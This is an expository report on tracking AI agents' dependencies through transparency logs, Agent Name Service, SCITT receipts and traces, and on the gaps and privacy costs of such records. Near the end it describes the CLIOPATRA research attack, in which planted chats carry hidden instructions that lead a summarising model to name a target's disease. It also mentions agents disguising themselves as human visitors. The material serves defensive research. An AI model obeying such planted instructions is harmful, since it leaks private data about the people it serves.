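A consistency proof shows that the log has not changed its earlier entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, which was the hash of `E` and `C`. To show that the eight-entry log still contains those six entries unchanged, the log supplies `E`, `C` and `D`. The monitor hashes `E` and `C` together and checks the result against the old root. It then hashes `C` and `D` to get `F`, hashes `E` and `F`, and checks that result against the new root. If the log had altered the second entry in the meantime, no value of `E` would match both roots.

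These proofs can't on their own expose a dishonest log that keeps two trees and shows one to a browser and the other to the website's owner, because each tree would pass every test separately. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from more than one operator. Since March 2021, Chrome has also checked some of the timestamps it encounters (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

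### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate authorities log their certificates because websites would otherwise lose visitors. Chrome won't accept an unlogged certificate, although Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* does not treat issuing one as misconduct. Under the policy, a certificate valid for up to 180 days normally needs timestamps from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

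Chrome first enforced the rule for Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's legal identity, and then for certificates from Symantec, a large authority at the time. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple enforces its own version. Firefox did not enforce the rule on desktop computers until February 2025, almost twelve years after the original specification (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

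Until recently, a company could still ask an authority to leave a certificate out of the logs, perhaps because only its own software used it. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) ended these exemptions for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Since 15 June 2026, they have had to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* tells customers they have been unable to opt out since 1 June.

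### What the logs have uncovered

Logs can reveal problems that complaints would not, as Symantec's case shows. In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. Symantec's staff had created the certificate during a test, and it was valid for one day. No visitor would have come across it, so without the log Google would probably never have known. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its certificates. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring company, found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. A wider investigation then led browsers to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, and Chrome finished doing so in 2018.

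The logs supplied evidence, but browser makers held the power over Symantec. They took years to use that power fully because so many websites depended on Symantec.

Log data can also show which certificates depend on the same log, because each certificate usually contains the timestamps of the logs it relies on. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes an investigation that began when somebody noticed a certificate with a timestamp from a new DigiCert log, which Chrome accepted but Apple did not yet. The investigator could search a database of every log's contents for other certificates with the same problem, whichever authority had issued them. A log of agents could work the same way if each entry named the agent's model. For example, anybody who discovered a flaw in the model atlas-3 could search for the agents built on it.

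### Costs and private host names

A copy of all the logs takes 51 terabytes in that database. Running a log can be expensive too. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) puts the yearly cloud bill for the older logs of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, at close to seven figures. Its databases had grown to between 7 and 10 terabytes for each six-month section of a log, and outside programs repeatedly overloaded them by trying to read a whole log. Aas says such costs have kept many organisations from running logs.

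*Static Certificate Transparency*, by the log monitor MerkleMap, disputes the figure and estimates that the databases should cost no more than $100,000–200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated machines. If that estimate is right, cost alone doesn't explain why there are so few operators. Reliability is another burden, since a log that misses its 24-hour deadline can lose browsers' trust, and Aas reports that several important logs have missed it.

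Public logs reduce website owners' privacy. A certificate lists the host names it covers, so a logged certificate for `merger-portal.agency.example` would reveal a merger to the booking agency's competitors. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warns that the logs permanently expose internal subdomains and the names of unreleased products. Companies can avoid some of this exposure by choosing generic names or by using a private certificate authority for internal systems. An agent log would create a similar problem, because a new entry could reveal a product months before its launch.

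### The current logs and their operators

Let's Encrypt closed its older logs in early 2026 and now runs only static logs, a newer format that Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023. A static log stores its tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each, which web servers can copy and serve efficiently without searching a database. It also adds each entry before returning a timestamp, so the operator never has to promise to add it later, but submissions take slightly longer.

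The new static format has allowed very small operators to run logs. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* names the three people who run its logs. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) reported that Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators by November 2025, and proposed that Chrome stop requiring a timestamp from an older log. Chrome's policy no longer lists that requirement. Apple still required such a timestamp in April 2026, so certificate authorities could not yet abandon the older logs.

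Most certificate authorities still rely on logs run by a few large companies. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the timestamps in newly issued certificates and found that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly among the available logs. The other authorities mostly used logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Valsorda's message and the replies mention only eight log operators.

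An old Chrome rule explains part of this. When there were few logs, Chrome required one timestamp from a Google log. It dropped the rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Four years later, Google's own certificate authority was still using submission software that followed the rule, according to a reply from its staff.

In another reply, John Schanck says that Firefox uses the logs to compile its list of revoked certificates, and that it had trouble reading several logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. If a certificate had timestamps only from those logs, Firefox could detect its revocation late or not at all.

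Logs also close eventually. In June 2026 DigiCert postponed closing some old logs after a complaint that nobody could download them in time (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*, posted to the CT policy discussion group). The tree proves that a log has not deleted entries while it runs, but does not guarantee that anyone will keep a copy after it closes.

### Agent Name Service

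The most direct attempt to apply this design to agents is Agent Name Service (ANS), which Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe in a draft they submitted to the IETF in April. It ties each agent to a domain name. If the booking agency registered its agent, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The agency sends a registration authority its domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent can receive requests, and a request for an identity certificate.
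2. The registration authority checks that the agency controls the domain.
3. The agent gets two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for the domain. The other names the version, as in `ans://v1.0.0.fares.agency.example`, and comes from a private authority.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, which adds it to a hash tree.
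5. Whenever the agency changes the agent's software or abilities, it registers a new version. The log links this to the previous one.

A client that wants to use the agent decides how much to check. At the "bronze" level it checks the certificates. "Silver" adds signed records in the domain name system, and "gold" adds proof that the registration is in the log.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of an agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent. An attacker has set up a convincing fake at a similar domain, with a valid website certificate. The basic registration would not stop this attack, because the attacker controls the fake domain and could register an agent there too. The log would help the supplier notice the fake, but perhaps only after the money had been sent. The draft's optional fields would protect better against this attack, because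 they can link an agent to an organisation through the organisation's LEI.

The other risk described in the draft is that a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS can prove which version the supplier declared and when, but not which software is running. A monitoring service compares the agent's public records with the log, but it does not inspect the model and can only publish what it finds. The operator might not know about a change. When HostCo switched versions of atlas-3 between two steps of a booking, the agency had changed nothing itself, so it would have had no reason to register a new version.

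An operator can supply a description of the agent at registration, and the description can optionally link to a list of the agent's software components. The log stores only a hash of the description, so readers could not look up an agent's components there. They would have to get the description elsewhere, and could then use the hash to check that it is the original.

ANS is still at an early stage. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS. The announcement includes endorsements from executives at GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Cisco, Salesforce and Infoblox but no figures on use. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has its own registry, according to its *Building trust at internet scale*. Ecosyste.ms shows that GoDaddy published a reference version of the software in May and that two people had bookmarked it by mid-June, though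 a count that early shows little. In November, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* offered software kits in three programming languages but still described the specifications as drafts under active development.

### SCITT's receipts for signed statements

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a more general design, strongly inspired by CT, as Bortzmeyer (2026) notes. A company signs a statement, such as "version 4 of this program passed our tests", and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt with proof that the statement is in the log. The company can attach the receipt to the statement so a customer can check both without contacting the log. ANS logs must issue such receipts, and Kühlewind and Birkholz would use them for their audit records.

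Like the signature on an agent card, a receipt does not make the statement true. It also covers only one issuer's statements, so if the booking agency logged that it had used the fare-search company 570,000 times, the fare-search company would have to log a separate statement to confirm or contradict this.

SCITT is further along than ANS. The IETF published its architecture as a proposed internet standard in June 2026 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). The common interface that software would use to communicate with a transparency service was still a draft in May (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026, *SCITT Reference APIs*). There is little public evidence that anyone uses SCITT for agents. When Birkholz shared the plan for agent auditing with the SCITT group, one participant, Dick Brooks, mentioned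 a trust registry that his company runs, but did not say that it covers agents.

### A log of agents is not a log of calls

A certificate log shows that an authority issued a certificate for the airline's website, but not how many people visit the site. ANS has the same limit. Its log would show that the booking agency registered an agent in March and a new version in May, and researchers could count each company's registered agents or see how often they change. The log would not show whether anyone used the agent, which model or tools it called, or how often it called them. Researchers could therefore use the log to list the points in the dependency graph, but not to draw the arrows between them.

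This hardly matters for the log's original purpose, because the agency could still watch the log for agents that someone else had registered under its name, much as Google watches for false certificates.

Laurie and colleagues point out that the technique could handle any kind of data, so it could be used to log calls. But a public entry for every call would reveal companies' suppliers and perhaps their customers' habits. It would also create a large amount of data. The agency is only a medium-sized business, but its 20,000 bookings a day, with five spans each, would produce 100,000 entries daily.

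At lower cost, the agency could build its own tree from each day's spans and send only the root to a public log. It could then settle a dispute about one span by disclosing that span with a proof of 17 hashes, which is enough for a tree of up to 131,072 (2^17) entries. The public would learn nothing from the root, and the agency could not rewrite the span later, though it could still leave a call out before building the tree. This arrangement would make the agency's records more reliable in a refund dispute, but a regulator would learn nothing about shared dependence until the agency handed over the spans or their totals.

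### Who could refuse an unlogged agent?

Certificate Transparency worked because a few companies make the browsers nearly everyone uses, and those browsers could reject unlogged certificates. Agents have no single equivalent to browsers, but several parties could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

| Party | What it could refuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A website, such as the airline's | Orders from agents without a receipt | It would lose sales to competitors that accept them |
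| A company that filters traffic for many websites | The same, for all its customers at once | It would gain a great deal of control over which agents can use the web |
| A payment network | Payments by unregistered agents | An agent could use a person's card details in the ordinary way |
| The software of an agent that calls other agents | To send work or money to an unregistered agent | Each developer can turn the check off |

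The analogy with certificates is weakest for the first three, which would be checking agents that visit them. A website that wants a secure connection has to show a certificate, and the browser can see whether the certificate has timestamps, but an unregistered agent can pass for a human visitor. A strict airline might therefore encourage agents to hide, and so know less than before. ANS is also a poor fit for visitors because registration requires a domain and an address that can receive requests, and many personal agents have neither.

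The analogy works better for agents that receive requests. When the user's agent contacts the booking agency's agent, it is much like a browser visiting a website. It could require a receipt and use another agent if there was none. Whoever writes the calling software would decide whether to require one, and a small number of companies make the most popular agents. If they all turned on this check by default, operators that wanted requests from those agents would have to register. The check would take fairly little work, since an agent can verify an attached receipt without contacting the log.

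Chrome's staged approach would suit agents too. Developers could start by requiring registration only from agents that receive large payments, then extend the rule to other agents once registration is routine.

Another possibility is to make logging part of the credential. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a plan to do this for websites. An authority would sign the root of a tree containing perhaps millions of certificates, and each site would present a proof that its certificate is in the tree, so an authority could not issue a certificate without logging it. The main reason for the change is that signatures able to withstand quantum computers are very large. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) is the draft standard, and in early 2027 Google plans to invite organisations that already run certificate logs to help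 introduce these certificates on the public web. If agent credentials were built this way, every credential would be logged, though agents could still operate without one.

Agent systems would also come to depend on whoever took on the browser's role. DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, warns that other applications have been using Chrome's list of approved logs without permission and could break when Google changes it. To protect its own users, Chrome stops requiring timestamps if its copy of the list is more than 70 days old. An agent scheme would need a similar safeguard, or a fault in one list of approved logs could stop properly functioning agents from working with each other.

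## Which agents and traffic would the records miss?

A public log lists only registered agents, and a trace covers only software that someone has set up to record its own activity. A dependency graph built from both would have gaps. How much they distort the graph depends more on which agents are missing than on how many.

### Five causes of missing records

| Cause | Example | Who may still have records | What the graph would lack |
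|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is self-hosted | A travel agency runs an open-weight model on its own server | The agency, and any outside tools the agent calls | The arrow from the agent to its model |
| The agent operates ordinary web pages | An agent buys a ticket on the airline's website with the customer's login | The agent's deployer | The airline's evidence that an agent placed the order |
| The agent never leaves the company | A bank's agent checks payments with the bank's own model and databases | The bank | The agent and everything it uses |
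| The tool keeps no records | An agent calls a volunteer's free currency converter | The agent's operator | Whatever the converter calls in turn |
| The operator is hiding | A fraudster runs an agent | Perhaps several companies, each with a small piece | Possibly everything |

Agents that operate web pages are a standard product, and make up five of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. When such an agent uses an airline's website, the deployer's trace might name only the browser as the tool, so the agent's connection to the airline could be missing from both the deployer's and the airline's records.

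Internal agents often leave some record outside the organisation that runs them. If the bank rents its model from an outside supplier, the supplier can count the bank's requests, although it may not know what they are for. Only an agent that runs entirely on the bank's own systems leaves no outside record. Chan and colleagues count such agents as deployed, and think visibility may matter most when a bank or a cloud company runs them, because so many others rely on these organisations.

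People who want to stay hidden can exploit several of these gaps at once. Chan and colleagues point out that someone could assemble an agent from several deployers' systems, none of which looks important enough on its own to attract oversight.

### How much model use is open-weight, and who can log it

In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to handle a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason is weaker now that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

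Several figures show how quickly companies and developers have taken up open-weight models, but each counts something different:

- **Tokens through a model router.** Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). All of this traffic passed through OpenRouter, which could log it.
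- **Tokens through a developer platform.** Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives a share of 11% in April and 36% in July. It counts only four laboratories that serve their own models, so it includes no self-hosting. The share reached 56% in August, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.
- **Tokens through a corporate gateway.** Databricks, a data software company, counts the tokens that its customers send through its gateway, including those bound for outside suppliers. The open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.
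- **Companies that pay for access.** Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) uses spending data from Ramp, a payments company. In July, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI paid for a platform serving open-weight or Chinese models. A company that downloaded a model for free would not count.
- **Developers.** SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of the 79% who used open models, 51% ran them in production, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. The published figures do not separate self-hosted models from hosted ones.

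None of these figures measures the share of agents that are self-hosted. The token counts are also a poor measure of the number of tasks. By November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21% of its requests, because agents resend long histories at every step.

Self-hosting is probably still the exception. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) finds that most people reach language models through cloud services, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often use open-weight models through the cloud too. Cost is one likely reason. In Mozilla's breakdown of the developer survey, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named difficulty deploying, hosting or scaling them.

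### Self-hosted models that are visible from outside

Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, two security companies spent 293 days looking for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. They found 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

This is a poor measure of how many such machines exist. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting. On the other hand, 36% of the machines appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. *OllamaDrama* (2026) adds that Ollama can pass requests on to models in the cloud, so some of these machines may not have been running the models themselves.

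About 48% of the machines advertised that their models could call tools, so they could have been part of an agent, but this doesn't show that they were.

The scan found that many machines depend on the same models and file format, which no supplier's call records would show. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families whether SentinelLABS counted machines, observations or days online. One compressed file format was present on 48% of machines. A flaw in a common model or format could affect thousands of these machines at once. Warning the owners would be hard, because the researchers could not even classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines.

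*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* describes how local use of models has come to rely on Hugging Face, a website that distributes them. The site's download counts could show which models are popular, but not how many machines run them.

### Why some gaps mislead more than others

In the six-company example, measured exposure to model A falls from 83% to 50% if all six companies report everything they know but the search tool's operator does not report. The table compares this with the effect of losing one company's records.

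| Who fails to report | Tasks on record | Tasks with a known path to model A | Measured exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6,000 | 5,000 | 83% |
| One of companies 1 to 5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Company 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| The search tool's operator | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% |

Suppose one of the six companies drops out at random. The regulator has a five in six chance of measuring 80% and a one in six chance of measuring 100%, which average out to the true 83%. With hundreds of companies, the errors from random dropouts would mostly be small. But the search tool's missing report always lowers the figure, however many other companies report.

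The regulator could at least see that something was missing, because the records of 2,000 tasks would end at the search tool. It could then report exposure as a range, from the confirmed 50% to a maximum of 83%. If an agent appeared in nobody's records, the regulator would have no sign that anything was missing.

For agents that are missing altogether, the error in a measured share is:

**Error = (share of tasks missing) × (model's share of recorded tasks − its share of missing tasks)**

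Suppose a market has 10,000 tasks a day. Hosted services handle 8,000, of which 800 (10%) use an open-weight model, model C. Self-hosted agents handle the other 2,000, of which 1,800 (90%) use model C. Model C's true share is 2,600 out of 10,000, or 26%, but a regulator with records only from hosted services would measure 10%. The error is the unrecorded share of tasks times the difference in usage rates, or 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −16 percentage points. If both groups used model C at the same rate, the missing records would cause no error in this estimate.

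Records that leave out self-hosted agents will almost certainly overstate the market's dependence on closed models and understate its dependence on open-weight ones, because people can normally self-host only the models they can download.

The missing tasks may also be unusually important. In a survey by Akamai, which sells computing services, 46.9% of teams that hosted their own AI used it in production for fraud and risk decisions, compared with 20.9% of teams that used hosted or centralised services. Akamai says this is because companies consider some data too sensitive to send to a hosted model. Akamai has an interest in promoting alternatives to centralised services, and the survey counted teams, not tasks. But if the pattern is general, a bank's records could be less complete for its fraud checks than for its marketing.

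Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, and that this may affect which companies tell the government most. Operators who break rules have the strongest reasons not to report, so the rate of misconduct would probably be lower among recorded agents than among all agents.

### Oversight by computing providers

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach agents that run outside a deployer's service. One is through the companies that rent out computing power. Running a very large number of agents takes a lot of hardware, which is often cheaper to rent than to buy. A provider that noticed a large deployment of agents could ask the customer to prove that it used identifiers or kept logs.

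The provider would have to recognise the agents first. OpenRouter does this by scoring each account on seven signals, including how often it calls tools and how long it pauses between requests. In October 2026, accounts it classed as agents used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for those it classed as human, and typically paused for 8.5 seconds rather than 47. OpenRouter can measure these signals because it handles the requests, but a company that only rents out machines would normally have much less information.

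The records would also miss small deployments. Large cloud companies hosted only 32% of the machines that SentinelLABS found, and home and telephone networks hosted another 32%. Stein and colleagues expect difficulty in collecting data from many small private hosts.

The idea also has serious dangers. Chan and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. The companies could infer sensitive facts about those customers, and attackers could steal the collected data.

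### Tools that serve only identified agents

The other approach is for tool providers to turn away agents without identifiers. A bank might accept payment requests only from agents whose identifiers come from deployers it trusts. This could work wherever the agent runs, including on somebody's own computer.

An agent could get around the rule by using the bank's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues think many users would still prefer the interface made for software because it is easier. They suggest that websites could also test for disguised agents or check people's identities before risky actions. But the tests would have to keep working as agents improved, and an agent might present forged or stolen documents at an identity check. Chan and colleagues leave open the question of how people could prove they are human without revealing who they are.

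Honest users could suffer too. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose one of those deployers, even if they all logged far too much or handled the users' language badly. Chan and colleagues warn that this could increase systemic risk in an already concentrated market.

A policy meant to reveal shared dependence could also increase it. Suppose company 6 runs its own copy of model B, and the airlines it deals with start refusing its agents. The company switches to a certified service that uses model A. The regulator's records improve, but total exposure to model A rises from 83% to 100%.

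Chan and colleagues propose ways to limit the damage. Free, open-source software could let people add identifiers to their own agents, and independent organisations could certify them, much as Let's Encrypt gives websites free certificates. Tool providers could require identifiers only for dangerous uses, such as work on scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Lawmakers could focus on businesses above a certain size, or reduce the legal liability of people who follow the standards instead of shutting out those who don't.

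Web Bot Auth now lets a self-hosted agent identify itself without a deployer, as long as its operator has a web domain. Both Web Bot Auth and Mastercard's Agent Pay mainly help identify agents whose operators are willing to have them identified.

### What standards and laws could change

Better standards would help most where operators are willing to keep records but find it too much work. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool can record calls to Ollama and to Model Context Protocol tools without changes to an agent's code, even when the connection is encrypted. A travel agency could use it to trace a self-hosted agent, for example. But the tool needs extensive access to the machine and can miss details available only inside the application. A gateway like the one from Databricks can count the model calls made by a company's internal agents, as long as every agent uses the gateway. Agents that operate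 web pages could sign their requests with Web Bot Auth.

Standards would not lead a bank to disclose its internal agents or a search company to name the models behind its tool. Both disclosures would probably require a legal duty. The duty on tool providers could be fairly light, since a yearly report on how much they use each model would restore most of the 33 percentage points missing in the six-company example.

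Governments could also use compulsory surveys to estimate what the records miss. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. A small random sample can give a better estimate than a much larger set of biased records. In the market of 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 would usually put model C's share within three points of the true 26%, while complete records of the 8,000 hosted tasks would put it at 10%. A survey of companies would be less precise, since some companies would not know about every agent their employees run.

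The records would still miss some agents, including those that run on private individuals' computers, those run from countries that do not cooperate, and those whose operators ignore the law. Missing one household's agent makes little difference to an estimate of who depends on a particular supplier. The greater risk is that thousands of households run the same flawed model, and scans and download counts may remain the best evidence of that.

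## What would the records give away about the people behind the agents?

A record of an agent's work can contain the user's aims, limits and reasons. Flanagan gives the example of someone asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved needs to know all of this, but the deployer receives it in a single message. A browsing history would show only that the person visited several airline websites.

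Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the people. This information may also be easier to collect, because one deployer can see activity that would otherwise be spread over many websites.

How much a record reveals depends on its type. OpenTelemetry's default spans leave out prompts and answers, so the interview would not appear in them. The audit records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would normally include the whole instruction.

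### What a record reveals without its content

Removing the conversation would not solve the problem. In the privacy section of their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz describe several things that the remaining fields give away:

- The shared identifier that connects a task's records also lets services link an agent's activity, and therefore its user's.
- The delegation chain shows each company the names or pseudonyms of everyone who took part earlier.
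- The parent identifiers show how the task branched, and the trace identifier shows roughly how large it was.
- A public log entry that contains only a hash still shows that an interaction took place at a certain time.

A trace identifier that changes with every task links only the calls within that task. But the draft's sample records also identify the user as `user-123`, and a service that received this label every time could track the person for years.

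There is experimental evidence that an agent can be identified from the pattern of its work. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and agents, where they could see the size and timing of the data but not its contents. A classifier trained on these patterns identified which of 50 known agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy.

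The researchers then sorted occupations into 12 groups and tried to infer each user's group from the agents they used. The correct group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include the correct group about 25% of the time. Accuracy rose as more agents appeared in a person's history. *ANT* (2026), which presents a dataset for similar research, also finds signs of an agent's task and individual steps in its network traffic. Someone who holds a trace gets much cleaner information than an eavesdropper, because the trace names each step and records exactly when it happened.

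### One traveller and three services

Suppose Alice's agent handles a trip like the one in Flanagan's example. It visits a health website and a careers website, neither of which asks for a name, and then books a flight.

| Service | What it learns | Shared identifier | Separate identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health website | Somebody wants to know whether it is safe to fly with epilepsy | `u-58` | `h-203` |
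| Careers website | Somebody is preparing for an interview at a bank in Zurich | `u-58` | `c-877` |
| Airline | Alice is flying to Zurich | `u-58` | `a-041` |

With the shared identifier, the services could pool their records and attach Alice's name to the epilepsy and the interview. A data broker that bought all three sets of records could do the same. Separate identifiers would not connect the records, although someone might still guess from the destination and the times that they belong together. Separate identifiers would also achieve little if Alice's agent gave all three services the same email address.

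Separate identifiers would, however, make exposure harder to measure. Suppose all three services rely on model A, and a regulator wants to know how many of 1,000 agent tasks would suffer if model A failed. The health website served 400 of the tasks, the careers website 300 and the airline 300. With a shared identifier, the regulator could count each task once. With separate identifiers, it would know only that the answer is between 400 and 1,000. The answer would be 400 if every task that used the other two services also used the health website, and 1,000 if no task used more than one service.

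A trusted auditor could restore the exact figure. The auditor would hold a table showing that `h-203`, `c-877` and `a-041` belong together, count the tasks and give the regulator only the total. But the auditor could also use the table to reconstruct Alice's trip, as could a thief, a dishonest employee or a government that demanded it. Deleting the table after each month's count would limit the damage, but the table would then be unavailable for any refund dispute that began later.

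Sometimes nobody needs the table. Alice's deployer already knows which services each task used. If each service disclosed that it used model A for every request, the deployer could count the affected tasks itself and report one number. If the health website used model A for only half its requests, the deployer could only estimate that number.

### What each protection costs

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest the first three protections in the table below, and Chan and colleagues suggest the other two.

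| Protection | What it hides | What it leaves visible | Cost to a study of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash in the record, with the content held elsewhere | Prompts, answers and tool results | The time and existence of the interaction | Little, as long as the names of models and suppliers stay readable |
| Encryption of the shared identifier to an auditor | The link between a user's calls, from the services | The same link, to the auditor | Only the auditor can join the records |
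| An opaque identifier where a task leaves a company | The earlier parties in the delegation chain | The company that sent the request | Paths stop at that company unless it discloses what the identifier stands for |
| Aggregation into totals | Individual tasks | Small groups, if the totals are too detailed | Nobody can check for overlaps or ask a new question later |
| Differential privacy | Whether any one person's data is in the totals | Large patterns | Rare dependencies can disappear |

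A plain hash does little to hide short, predictable content. If a record contains the hash of a cabin class, anyone can hash the few possible classes and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this.

Totals can also leak information. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. The published table shows 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", and leaves out "high" because the group is too small. A reader can work out that exactly one conversation was "high".

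Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A calculation *M* has the property if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of results *E*:

**Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ**

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) allows a small chance of a larger leak. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given record as without it. Protecting a person instead of a single record requires the same limit to hold when all of that person's records are added or removed together.

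The noise distorts small totals more than large ones. Suppose no customer makes more than 50 bookings a month, and the booking agency reports that 570,000 bookings a month used the fare-search service. With ε = 1 for each customer, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 71 bookings, which hardly affects a total that large. But if the agency used its backup payment company for only 60 bookings, the noise would typically be about as large as the total. The regulator might then overlook the backup company, as it could if it had only a small sample of traces.

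Every extra total also weakens the guarantee or requires more noise. If the agency published 40 totals and one customer's bookings could affect all of them, the noise on each would rise to about 2,800 under the simplest method, which is still only 0.5% of 570,000.

### Studying use without reading conversations

Anthropic already studies how people use its Claude models without its analysts reading their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights:

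1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a description of each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, the system reproduced the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guesses. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic's own checks found very little private information remaining by the final step.

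In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the system for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in over half of the conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

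A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation but plans to require larger groups and make such wording less likely to appear. These changes would make the system safer but less useful to researchers studying shared dependence, who would want to know which tool it was. The pilot also left out business and API customers, who probably run many of the agents that matter most.

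*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker might defeat the protections. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known details, so that the software groups them with the target's chat. The minimum group size in the test is 50, so the software keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it. Hidden instructions in the planted chats then tell the model to name the disease in its description of the group.

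The researchers tested this on their own copy of the system, using invented medical chats as targets among 1,000 public ones. With Claude models, the basic attack found the correct disease in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based only on the known details. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when the description named a disease, every answer was correct. This version worked for 26% of targets when there were 1,000 chats, but only 2% when there were 100,000.

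Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it samples conversations at random and publishes the sampling dates only afterwards. If a study sampled one conversation in 100, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still have only a 1% chance of being sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already create large numbers of conversations. The danger to a typical user seems small, but the protection depends on the attack being difficult and is not mathematically guaranteed.

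Liu and colleagues built and compared a simplified version of Clio and a differentially private alternative. The private version covered 72% of the simplified version's topics at the weakest privacy setting they tested and 8% at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even then, the guarantee protected only single conversations, not everything one person had written.

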